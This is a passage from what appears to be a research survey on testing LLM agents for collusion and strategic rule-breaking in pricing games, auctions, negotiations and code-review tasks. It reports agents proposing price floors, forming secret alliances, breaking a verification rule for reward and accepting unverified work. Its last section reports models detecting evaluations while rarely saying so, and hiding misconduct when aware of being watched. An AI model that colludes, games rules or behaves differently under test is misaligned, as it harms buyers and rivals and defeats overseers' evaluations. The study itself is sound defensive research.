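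Identical prices can be just as misleading. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, all the sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there, and they described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. An auditor who relied on the matching prices and the notes would have found a cartel, even though the sellers were earning less than half the competitive profit.

### Measuring dependence between agents

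Another kind of test checks whether agents' actions depend on one another, regardless of price. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a guessing game to do this. Ten agents each pick a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not know the size of the group or see one another's guesses. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

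The game is difficult because identical agents all make the same guess. Suppose the target is 204 and all ten agents search by halving the remaining range. They first guess 25 each, for a total of 250, which is too high. They then guess 12, 18, 21, 19 and 20, and the last of these gives a total of 200. Ten equal whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten, so the agents can't reach 204 unless at least one of them guesses differently from the rest.

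Riedl first converts each guess into its difference from an equal share of the target. With a target of 204, the share is 20.4, so a guess of 25 becomes +4.6. Riedl then sorts each agent's differences into two groups, high and low, to keep the number of possible combinations small.

The next step is to measure how well the present predicts the next round. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity, Y, from knowing another, X:

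I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. It is zero if X and Y are independent. If X and Y are each high half the time and one always determines the other, it is one bit. In time-delayed mutual information, X comes from this round and Y from the next.

Riedl then splits the information that two agents' current guesses give about their next pair of guesses:

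total = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundant + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either agent alone, such as when both always make the same guess, while synergistic information is available only from the two together. For example, suppose two agents guess independently, each guessing high half the time, and the next result is "high" when, and only when, exactly one of them guesses high. One agent's guess alone doesn't help predict the result, but both guesses determine it completely, so the synergy is one bit.

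A further test applies the same idea to the whole group. It measures how much information the group's current error gives about its next error, then subtracts the information that each agent gives separately. A positive result means that the group's current error predicts the next one better than the agents' separate contributions do when added together. The test can miss synergy in groups with a lot of redundancy, because it subtracts the same information once for every agent.

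Short records tend to produce positive information estimates by chance, so Riedl compares the results with shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses among agents within a round, which removes any stable roles. Riedl describes the other in two ways. In the main text, it shifts agents' records in time so that they no longer line up. In the appendix, it moves blocks of rounds for all agents together, which keeps the records lined up and breaks only the longer links over time. The main-text version tests dependence between agents more directly.

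Shuffling cannot remove everything that agents share, because they all receive the same feedback. Riedl also uses a scripted control, an agent that searches by halving the range and does not try to complement the other agents. Subtracting its behaviour leaves whatever the shared feedback and the halving rule cannot explain.

The main experiment had 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions: the game's instructions only, instructions plus a persona for each agent, and instructions plus personas and a request to think about what the others might do. On the two-agent test, about 32 per cent of groups had significantly more synergy than their shuffled data, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. On the whole-group test, only about 3.5 per cent did, which is fewer than expected by chance. A combined test of all these p-values was still highly significant, but such a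 test can depend heavily on a few extremely small values.

Riedl also repeated the two-agent test with three groups of guesses instead of two. These p-values test whether synergy was above zero:

| Condition | After removing each agent's time trend | After removing the scripted agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Personas | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Personas and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

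After the time trend is removed, only the first two conditions show synergy, but with the scripted baseline, only the third does. Riedl considers the scripted baseline stricter and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. This interpretation is plausible and fits the third condition, in which agents were prompted to complement the group. But a Holm correction for the three conditions would raise the p-value of 0.025 to 0.075, so the evidence is fairly weak. The three conditions also had similar success rates, so any coordination brought no clear advantage.

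### Tests from antitrust

Economists have tested for dependence among bidders since long before LLM agents existed. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, developed two tests for sealed bids and applied them to road maintenance contracts in the American Midwest. The starting point is an equation that predicts each firm's bid from public information:

bid = constant + a × own cost factors + b × rivals' cost factors + residual.

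An equation predicts each firm's bid from cost factors such as its distance from the site and how busy it already is. Under competition, the differences between actual and predicted bids, called residuals, should be unrelated across firms. This is called conditional independence. If two firms repeatedly bid above or below their predictions on the same contracts, they may have agreed on their bids, or they may have responded to something missing from the equation, such as difficult ground at the site.

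The second condition is exchangeability, which means that a and b are the same for every firm. If two firms swapped costs, they should also swap bids. If firm A bids less when firm C is close to the site but ignores how close firm B is, A may be competing with C and not with B.

An experimenter can apply these tests more strictly than an antitrust agency can, for instance by swapping two sellers' costs and repeating the run. The exchangeability test works best when all sellers use the same model, because different models may respond differently even without coordinating.

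In repeated games, testing whether agents' choices are independent given their full history can reveal a secret channel but will miss tacit collusion. Suppose two LLM sellers choose prices at the same moment, with separate random draws and no hidden channel. Given everything in both contexts, their choices are independent even if they are colluding, because any understanding between them works through the past prices that both have seen. To run the test, the experimenter can save both contexts, generate each seller's next price many times, and check whether the actual pairs of prices match more often than independent draws would.

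### Environment, model or interaction

Agents may act alike because they face the same environment, run on the same model, or respond to one another. Scripted agents show how much similarity the environment can produce. Isolated copies of the LLM agent add the effect of the shared model, and replay agents help separate out the effect of interaction.

Consider the two-seller pricing game with one change: in round 50 of every run, demand rises. In 80 of 100 runs, both LLM sellers raise their prices by at least ten cents within three rounds. This looks like a concerted price rise. The experimenter then runs the controls, with these invented results:

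| Runs | Both raise prices | What could make them act alike |
|---|---|---|
| Two scripts | 30 of 100 | The rise in demand |
| Two isolated LLM copies | 55 of 100 | Demand and the shared model |
| One live LLM seller and one replay agent | 60 of 100 | Also the live seller following the recording |
| Two live LLM sellers | 80 of 100 | Also each seller responding to the other |

Each script raises its price when its own sales grow and ignores its rival. Both raise their prices in only 30 runs because sales are noisy. The rise in demand alone can therefore produce some joint price rises, but a different script might produce more.

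Each isolated copy of the LLM seller plays against a script in its own run. The two runs share a seed, so both copies face the same changes in demand, but neither receives the other's prices. The experimenter pairs their records afterwards. The increase from 30 to 55 comes from using the model instead of the script, perhaps because the model responds quickly to rising sales or tends to choose round numbers.

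In the replay runs, one seller is live and the other repeats prices from an earlier run between two LLM sellers with the same seed, so only the live seller can react to the other's prices. Both prices rise in 60 runs, 20 fewer than with two live sellers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this difference is about 8 to 32 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Something in the two-way exchange makes joint price rises more common.

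Sellers in a price war also respond to each other, so two-way exchange doesn't by itself show coordination. Coordination becomes much more plausible if the live pairs earn more than the pairs with a replay agent, but finding out whether the sellers punish deviations requires a scripted price cut.

Replay agents work best over short periods. A recording that stays at 1.92 while the live seller undercuts it will look strange after a few rounds, and the live seller may start to exploit it. The live seller's behaviour then reflects an unusually passive opponent. Using a different seed for the recording would also spoil the comparison, because the recorded seller would be reacting to demand changes that the live seller never saw.

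Lee's experiment had no isolated copies, but its first round can serve as a control because no seller had yet seen any prices. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at 2.50, so matching opening prices among copies of one model are not evidence that the copies interacted. Matching prices still matter to buyers, because if every shop in a town used the same model, prices could start high everywhere without any contact between the shops.

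The mixed markets give better evidence of interaction. Gemini and Claude sellers opened 50 cents apart, yet in 14 of their 20 shared markets they ended with equal profits, usually because they had settled on the same price. A common default cannot explain this. Matching to the cent so often suggests that sellers were following one another, although separate searches for the most profitable price might have brought their prices close together.

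Sellers also did not need to share a model to reach high prices. Markets that mixed Gemini and Claude sellers had an average collusion index of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for Gemini alone and 0.79 for Claude alone. Markets with one seller from each of the four models had an index of 0.02, compared with an average of 0.40 for the single-model markets. None of the differences between mixed and single-model markets remained significant in Lee's main test after correction for the number of comparisons, but the four-model result remained significant after correction in a second test.

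### What messages prove

When agents can talk, their messages may provide direct evidence of coordination. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes in detail the 2025 auctions that followed *BAZAAR* and included a chat channel. The prompts told the traders to maximise profit, without suggesting that they coordinate. OpenAI's o3 read the logs and scored each agent's conduct from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share of games in which a model scored at least 7 ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4.

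In many of the messages, sellers explicitly proposed minimum prices, asked for agreement or arranged to take turns winning. No control group is needed to show that sellers made these proposals, or that their instructions did not ask for them. In American antitrust law, an agreement among competitors to fix prices is generally illegal whether or not it works, so for some purposes the messages may be enough evidence.

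The sellers' messages do not show that the agreements raised prices. One DeepSeek R1 seller wrote, "Set min ask 66 to maintain profit. Cost 65." Setting a floor one dollar above cost is an attempt to fix prices, but sellers might well have charged 66 without it. A Claude Sonnet 4 seller took credit for pushing the price from 66 to 83, but the price might have risen anyway.

The scores also combine different kinds of conduct. With messages between sellers switched off, a Claude Opus 4 seller told a buyer, "I'll ask 40, you bid 64, clearing at 52", and scored 9. A buyer and a seller who agree on a price are usually just making a deal. In a sealed auction, the agreement may give them an unfair advantage over their rivals, but it is very different from a cartel of sellers.

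The obvious control is to run the same auctions without chat. A more precise one would deliver messages recorded in a different run, so that sellers still receive talk about price floors but cannot reach an agreement with their actual rivals. Scripted sellers could also test the judge, o3. One group would send price-fixing messages but quote prices from a fixed rule that ignores them, while another would chat harmlessly and always hold a high price. If o3 gave the first group high scores and the second low ones, its scores would be measuring talk rather than market conduct.

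### Gains over a baseline

Collusion can also be defined by its effects. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) uses a definition from Foxabbott and colleagues, in which members of a group gain and everyone else loses, compared with a baseline. Its baseline was a game in which no player had a secret tool.

In Liar's Bar, one of the games tested, four players take turns laying cards face down and claiming that they match a target card. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge faces a higher risk of elimination. After 20 games, an agent could accept a secret tool, either a private chat channel or a set of strategic hints, and invite a partner.

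With the private channel, partners challenged claims 30.7 per cent of the time, compared with 97.6 per cent in the baseline. Their scores rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game, although they bluffed only slightly more often. About 74 per cent of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. The messages, the drop in challenges and the higher scores are consistent with one another, so together they are stronger evidence of coordination than any of them alone. The results with hints are less informative because the hints included instructions to stop challenging each other, so the fall in challenges there partly measures obedience.

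Zeng and Rudzicz measured how evenly the players shared the points with

equality = 1 − (sum of all score differences) / (2 × number of players × total score),

where the sum counts each pair of players twice. Four players with scores of 30, 30, 10 and 10 have an equality of 0.75. In Liar's Bar, it was 0.741 without tools, 0.694 with hints and 0.595 with the private channel. The comparison used only three random seeds, and equality alone does not reveal who gained. A market with two skilled players and two weak ones would also score low.

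Scripts could separate the effect of the pact from the effect of everything else the partners discussed. Researchers could script two players to bluff as often as the LLM agents and challenge everyone except each other. If these players also scored about 32 points, the promise not to challenge each other would be enough to explain the gain.

Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time, even though the offer called the tools secret and unfair. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused the tools under that description but often accepted them when the offer described them neutrally. A test of whether agents will join a secret alliance therefore needs to word the offer in several ways.

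A definition based on gains excludes some of the earlier cases. Sellers in the auctions of Agrawal and colleagues earned less on average when they could exchange messages, so any coordination between them brought no gain. Lee's GPT sellers earned less than competitive profits. The definition can also mistake skill for coordination, because an agent may gain at others' expense by playing better. The baseline therefore has to keep the agents' skill the same and remove only their ability to work together, as the games without secret tools did.

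### A computed optimum instead of scripts

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested for collusion within teams that are supposed to cooperate, using tasks whose best solution the experimenter can calculate. The agents scheduled hospital patients, shared out software jobs or arranged meetings. Each agent discussed its plans with the others and then chose its actions, and the software added up the rewards.

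The main measure is regret, the difference between the best possible total reward and the total the team actually earned. If the best division of jobs is worth 100 points and the team gets 85, its regret is 15. Each agent also has its own regret, the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice. Coalition advantage is the average regret of agents outside a suspected group minus the average regret of those inside it. If outsiders could each have gained six more points and insiders two, the coalition advantage is four.

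This method avoids the problem of choosing a script, because the optimum does not depend on anyone's idea of normal behaviour. But teams also miss the optimum through simple mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues therefore added a control group that gave the same LLM agents only a public channel, and compared it with teams in which two agents also had a secret channel.

When the two agents had no instruction to collude, the secret channel increased coalition advantage in 11 of the 19 models tested. This is weak evidence by itself, because if the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in 11 or more models about 32 per cent of the time. When the agents were told to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models. A result of 15 or more would happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

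The agents' words and actions often did not match. A language model that scored the conversations for collusion gave clearly higher scores to only two of the 19 models in the uninstructed condition. Across models, its scores were weakly and negatively correlated with coalition advantage. Nakamura and colleagues also found agents that planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions, a pattern they call "collusion on paper". Monitoring only the messages would have falsely flagged these agents and missed others that gained an advantage without suspicious talk.

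Even when two agents with a secret channel gain a real advantage, they may not intend to harm the team. The extra channel can help them divide work more efficiently, which may raise their rewards. In one secret message that Nakamura and colleagues present as unprompted collusion, an agent claims a job that suits it and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication. A third group, in which two agents have an extra channel that everyone else can read, could help separate the two effects.

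Computed optima are also limited to fairly simple tasks, with an explicit goal, a single round of decisions, and a way for the experimenter to find the best solution. Measuring coalition advantage requires knowing in advance which agents might be colluding. A market with ten sellers has 45 possible pairs, so testing all of them at the 5 per cent level would give about two false alarms even if nobody colluded.

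## Testing for strategic deviation with scripted opponents

The most profitable reply to an opponent, called the best response, is much easier to compute when the opponent is a script, because the experimenter knows the script's rule. The experimenter can then measure how far the learned agent departs from the best response. They can also change the script so that a different reply is most profitable, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

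### Classic strategies in repeated games

In the prisoner's dilemma that Affonso used, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. The best response to tit-for-tat in a ten-round game is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. Cooperating throughout earns 30, and defecting throughout earns 14.

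Now suppose the opponent defects at random in 20 per cent of rounds. Defecting earns an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 points a round, and cooperating earns 2.4. The agent's choices do not affect the script's later moves, so the best response is to defect every time. An agent that responds to incentives should therefore learn to treat the two scripts differently, while an agent that cooperates equally with both is probably following a habit.

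Fontana and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that defected at various rates. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), all three models cooperated at least as much as a typical human player. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent seldom defected, and *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) reports that their behaviour changed at a defection rate of 30 per cent. With Affonso's payoffs, forgiving an opponent that defects at random 20 per cent of the time would forfeit more than 40 per cent of the possible earnings. It makes sense for an agent to cooperate for a few rounds while it learns what kind of opponent it faces, but 100 rounds is more than enough time to learn this.

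Newer models differ far more from one another. In Affonso's experiment, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The opponents included tit-for-tat and grim trigger, a script that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds, when nobody could punish a defection. Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the final round, which was the best response to any of these opponents. However, the published rates combine games against scripts with games against LLMs, so they do not show how closely a model's whole game matched the best response to any one script.

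A model's cooperation rate may also depend on how the experimenter describes the game. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes a test of this. One LLM agent plays ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a random player, a constant cooperator, a constant defector and a copy of itself, with 30 runs per condition. The experimenter then varies the agent's persona, the wording of the rules and the format of its memory. If a new persona changes the agent's behaviour as much as a new opponent does, the opponent's strategy is a poor explanation for that behaviour.

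### Changing what pays

The same idea can test whether an agent breaks a rule for gain. Suppose an LLM seller in the two-seller pricing game is told never to charge more than 1.50. In some runs its rival is a script that always charges the competitive price of 1.47, and in others the script always charges 1.94.

Against the cheap script, breaking the cap lowers the LLM seller's profit from 0.22 a round at the cap of 1.47 to 0.19 at 1.67. Against the expensive script, 1.67 is the best response and raises profit by 9 per cent, from 0.38 at the cap to 0.42. If nearly all the breaches happen against the expensive script, the seller is probably responding to the incentive and is not merely unreliable.

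The agent could also be imitating its rival's high price. To check, the experimenter can keep the high-price script and fine the agent 0.05 for every round in which it prices above the cap. The rival's prices stay the same, but breaking the cap is no longer profitable. An agent that breaks the cap for profit should stop, while one that imitates its rival regardless of profit would continue.

### TERMS-Bench

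Real opponents usually have private information, such as the lowest price they would accept. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, built this into a scripted negotiator. An LLM agent acts as buyer or seller and bargains over one price. Its counterpart has a hidden price limit, a hidden level of urgency and a hidden stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Fixed formulas determine the chances that the counterpart accepts an offer or walks away. If it continues, its next price is

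next price = last price − λ × (last price − limit) + noise.

For example, if a selling counterpart last asked for 120 and has a limit of 80 and a λ of 0.25, it will ask for 110 next, ignoring the noise. If λ stays the same, it will then ask for 102.50. However, λ changes during the negotiation. It is higher if the counterpart is urgent or conciliatory, and falls if the LLM agent has just made a large concession. The language model GPT-5.2 puts each of the counterpart's moves into words but cannot change the price or the decision.

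Because the formulas are known, Zhang and colleagues could compute a near-optimal bargaining policy by working backwards from the last round. They tested 13 LLMs and three simple scripts on the same 1,800 negotiations. In each offer, the scripts conceded 1, 10 or 30 per cent of the remaining distance to their own limit. In a third of the negotiations, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so no acceptable deal existed. The table gives some of the results. The available gain is the difference between the two limits when a deal is possible. A serious breach is an invalid move, a price outside the permitted range or a price worse than the agent's own limit.

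| Agent | Share of available gain | Share of computed optimum | Negotiations with a serious breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 76% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 67% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60% | 68% | 2.1% |
| Script conceding 30% | 39% | 43% | 0.0% |
| Script conceding 1% | 27% | 31% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19% | 22% | 0.0% |

Twelve of the 13 LLMs beat all of the scripts, and the exception, GPT-4o mini, lost to all of them. Even the best LLMs earned about a quarter less than the computed policy.

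To find out why, Zhang and colleagues repeated negotiations with extra information. In one version, they gave the model the exact probability of each of the counterpart's possible types, given the counterpart's moves so far. In another, they told it the true type. For Claude Opus 4.6, the probabilities closed 18 per cent of the gap to the optimum and the true type closed another 53 per cent. The remaining 29 per cent came from failing to make the best use of this information. For GPT-4o mini, that failure accounted for 98 per cent of a much larger gap.

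The counterpart also came in six variants, and the agent never learned which one it faced. Four of the variants formed two pairs that each shared a pricing rule, but one variant in each pair sent revealing messages and the other sent noncommittal ones. All 13 models earned less when the messages were revealing, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the available gain. Since only the messages differed within a pair, the models apparently reacted badly to the tone of the text, for instance by conceding too much to a friendly counterpart.

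### Skill and misconduct

Claude Opus 4.6 took far more of the available gain than any script in TERMS-Bench and committed no serious breaches, so its advantage came from skill. GLM-5.1 bargained about as well but broke a rule in 1.3 per cent of its negotiations, while GPT-4o mini bargained badly and broke none. A high score therefore does not show whether an agent behaved properly, and neither does the profit an LLM agent makes by exploiting a simple pricing rule.

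Some of GLM-5.1's breaches were offers beyond its own limit in negotiations where no acceptable deal existed. An agent that breaks its limit mostly when it has no other way to reach a deal is responding to circumstances. But GLM-5.1 closed no deals in those negotiations, and any deal beyond its limit would have lost money, so the behaviour looks more like a failure to walk away than an attempt to cheat.

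To identify misconduct, the experimenter needs a list of forbidden acts, written before the runs. Each entry should describe something that a program or a human reader can find in the log. For a pricing agent, it might look like this:

| Forbidden act | Evidence in the log | Similar act that is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Charging more than 1.50 | A price above 1.50 | Charging exactly 1.50 in every round |
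| Proposing a minimum price to a rival | A message that names the price | Matching a rival's public price |
| Telling a buyer a false cost | A stated cost that differs from the assigned one | Declining to state the cost |
| Opening another seller's private files | A record of the file access | Estimating a rival's cost from its prices |

Without such a list, even false statements can be hard to classify, as with the announcements in Bhandary and colleagues' resource game when agents had no explicit permission to lie. Last-round defection can also be hard to classify, because it is good play if the instructions say only to maximise points but misconduct if they say to cooperate in every round.

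### Forced deviations

Two learned agents might keep prices high when they play each other because each has learned that the other punishes price cuts. Beating a script does not show whether this is the reason. Calvano and colleagues tested it in 2020 by forcing one of their Q-learning sellers to cut its price.

The two sellers chose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. They learned until neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds, and by then they were capturing about 85 per cent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring. Calvano and colleagues then made one seller cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round. After that, both sellers followed their learned strategies again.

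The rival cut its own price in the next round. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. Its cut was roughly the same size however large the forced cut had been. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the cheating seller's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts and then forgive them.

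In October 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test with 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers and added several others:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price for a round | The rival cut its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs |
| Force one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level | The rival cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
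| Calculate the profit from the one-round cut | The cut lost money in 946 of 1,024 pairs |
| Calculate the profit from the best possible deviation | It gained 17.5% on average |
| Match sellers with partners from other training runs | The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |

The price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The original pattern is clearly real, but the response to a price rise is difficult to explain as punishment for cheating, because a seller that raises its price to the monopoly level gives up customers. Epivent and Lambin had already found the same response in this game. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a punishment rule could in theory apply to any departure from the usual price, including a rise.

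They offer a mechanical explanation for the return to high prices. Each seller's strategy is a table that lists its next price for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. Once learning stops, every pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so the prices must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 markets, all 225 starting pairs led to the same final price pair or cycle. Prices in those markets would therefore return to it after any disturbance, whatever its cause.

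Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also ran the test on tables filled with random numbers, which are in effect scripted agents. Prices returned to their earlier level in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for the trained sellers, and the return took almost three times as long. Much of what looks like forgiveness can therefore happen without any learning. Calvano and colleagues argued against a mechanical explanation because, after a small forced cut, both prices fell further before recovering instead of moving straight back. This argument is not decisive, because a table of 225 entries could also lead prices back by an indirect route.

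### Strategy or too little exploration

The 17.5 per cent gain is the most serious problem for the punishment account. Calvano and colleagues had calculated that their sellers lost only 0.2 per cent on average by not playing the best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that calculation as covering one price change followed by a return to the old strategy, whereas their own covers a complete plan, which can keep deviating and take the rival's reactions into account. Sellers could have earned more by deviating but had never learned how, because they had stopped trying new prices. In five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment, the average gain was still 10.4 per cent.

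Other evidence suggests that the algorithms explored too little. With 200 possible prices instead of 15, the same amount of training covered a much smaller share of the possible situations, and the average price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices became competitive when short-sighted algorithms also updated their estimates for prices they had not chosen. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes how learning algorithms' estimates can become linked in a way that keeps prices high without monitoring or punishment.

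In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied to Asker and colleagues that the two sets of algorithms explore differently, and that those that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports punishment followed by recovery in every run it kept. But it had excluded the runs in which the tested deviation was profitable, which left those most likely to show effective punishment. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) found a likely punishment in only two of 50 experiments.

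Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, give some support to both sides. They held each trained strategy fixed and computed the best response to it. They found no credible threats, meaning punishments that would be profitable to carry out. Yet some Q-learning strategies kept prices high against an opponent playing the best response, so undercutting those strategies was not worthwhile.

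The one-round test shows that a simple price cut usually loses money against these sellers, but not that they recognise cheating or that no other deviation would be profitable. To support either claim, an experimenter has to force price rises as well as cuts, and compute the best deviation where possible.

Nobody can list every situation an LLM seller could face, but the sellers' written plans provide another kind of evidence. Fish and colleagues found concerns about price wars in these plans, and showed experimentally that such plans led the sellers to charge more. This supports the idea that fear of retaliation keeps LLM sellers' prices high, although a seller can fear a price war that its rival would never start.

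A forced-deviation test for LLM sellers should use a script to make the deviation. If the experimenter overrides an LLM seller's price instead, that seller's history will contain a price it did not choose, and the resulting confusion may affect its later behaviour. A cleaner method is to save the market after prices have settled, replace one seller with a script, and run three continuations from that point. The script holds its predecessor's price in the first, cuts it for one round in the second, and raises it for one round in the third. If the remaining LLM seller lowers its price only after the cut, it is at least distinguishing a cut from the other two moves. If it lowers its price equally often in all three continuations, the script's move is not the cause.

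### Replacing a partner

Replacing one agent in a pair can show whether collusion depends on the pairing or on the individual agents. For Q-learning sellers it seems to depend on the pairing, since the price index fell by 80 per cent when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers that had not trained together. LLM agents may be different. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) replaced one of two LLM agents after they had begun to break a rule together.

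In each episode, both agents check a piece of computer code, exchange evidence and then accept or reject each other's work. The rule allows them to accept only after receiving their partner's complete log. Logs are at least 2,000 characters long, but the agents have two rounds of messages with a limit of 200 characters each, so they can follow the rule only by rejecting. Accepting usually earns more points, because an agent gets 10 points for judging its partner's work correctly and most of the work is correct. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept.

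Pairs that never received a reward never colluded. For each of three models, Cahyono took 15 rewarded pairs that had colluded twice, saved their histories and continued each history under different conditions:

| After the pair had colluded twice | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stopped and both agents told: episodes with collusion | 56% | 100% | 97% |
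| Reward stopped, one agent replaced: verdicts in which the remaining agent accepted | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Reward stopped, one agent replaced: verdicts in which the newcomer accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continued, one agent replaced: runs that colluded twice again | 15 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Reward continued, both replaced: runs that colluded twice again | 2 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

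Without the reward, replacing one agent ended the pair's collusion because the new agent always rejected, although the remaining agent kept accepting most of the work without a log. When the reward continued, collusion returned, and for GPT-6-Luna and Gemini it was more common than when both agents were new. DeepSeek agents colluded so readily that the comparison is uninformative for them.

The rule-breaking never appeared without the reward, so it began as a response to an incentive. Once it had formed, it no longer depended on the incentive, so it fits the definition of strategic deviation less well. Erasing both agents' memories ended it in every case, which suggests that the agents had come to treat a short summary as good enough evidence. When Cahyono removed the message limit, which made the rule practical to follow, and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted that work in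 only 2 of 135 cases.

The misconduct also did not spread to other rules. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked agents whether they had received the full log. The partner lost 10 points if an agent truthfully answered "no", yet none of the 60 answers from colluding agents was a lie. This is a good reason to score each forbidden act separately.

### What a scripted newcomer would add

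Cahyono's newcomers were fresh LLM agents whose behaviour could vary and adapt. While the reward continued, a newcomer could learn from its own results to accept, so the return of collusion reflects both the newcomer's learning and the remaining agent's persistence. The newcomer could also influence its partner. Without the reward, GPT-6-Luna's remaining agent accepted 88 per cent of the time beside its old partner and 73 per cent beside a newcomer. For Gemini, the rates were 100 and 56 per cent.

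A scripted newcomer would behave the same way in every run. One version could always reject and send a stored summary of its work. A second could do the same and quote the rule, to test whether a reminder changes the remaining agent's behaviour. A third could always accept, to test whether a willing partner is enough to restore the old acceptance rate. These scripts are practical because Cahyono fixed the sequence of code problems in advance, so the experimenter could prepare the summaries.

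Scripts would be even more useful in markets, where Cahyono's attempts at the same experiment failed. In a two-seller pricing game, three of the five markets settled on collusive prices. When a fresh LLM seller replaced one of the sellers, both prices stayed in the collusive range in only 9 of 30 rounds, compared with all 30 without a replacement. But prices left that range because the fresh sellers opened above the monopoly price, so the replacement ended collusion by raising prices even further. If the newcomer had instead been a script that always charged the competitive price of 1.47, the experimenter could have seen whether the old seller moved towards 1.47, its best response, or stayed near the monopoly price and lost most of its customers.

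### When the agent recognises a script or a test

An LLM agent may work out that its opponent is a simple program. Taking advantage of this shows skill, but the test then measures how the agent treats programs, which may differ from how it treats people or other LLM agents. The agent may also suspect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

Models often suspect that they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time. A pricing game may arouse less suspicion than those tests did, but an experimenter cannot safely assume that a current model believes a simulated market is real.

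Models do not always say when they suspect they are being evaluated. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness of the evaluation in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, so searching the agents' messages for words such as "test" would miss most cases. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being evaluated, and decreased when they added it. A clean record against scripts is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than a breach is of misconduct, because a suspicious agent is more likely to hide misconduct than to misbehave when it otherwise would not.

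An experimenter can make a script harder to recognise by varying its parameters between runs, adding small random changes to its prices and giving it the same kind of name as an LLM agent. If agents exchange messages, a language model can put the script's moves into words, as in TERMS-Bench. Neutral descriptions help to disguise the game itself. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never named the game to the models and had them choose between blue and yellow.

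The experimenter should also measure whether the disguise worked. After each run, a separate copy of the agent can read the history and guess whether the opponent was a script or a language model. Using a copy keeps the question from affecting the play. If half of 40 opponents were scripts, random guessing would produce about 20 correct answers on average, and 26 or more only about 4 per cent of the time.

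A more direct check is to vary what the agent is told about its opponent. In half of the runs against each type, the experimenter says that the opponent is a simple program, and in the other half that it is an AI agent. Since the actual opponent is the same, a difference in the agent's behaviour between the two descriptions measures the effect of its beliefs. Cahyono tried something similar by telling the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent that a new agent had replaced its partner. The remaining agent accepted unverified work in 73 per cent of verdicts, the same rate as without the announcement.

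## Separating drift in the agents from change in the environment

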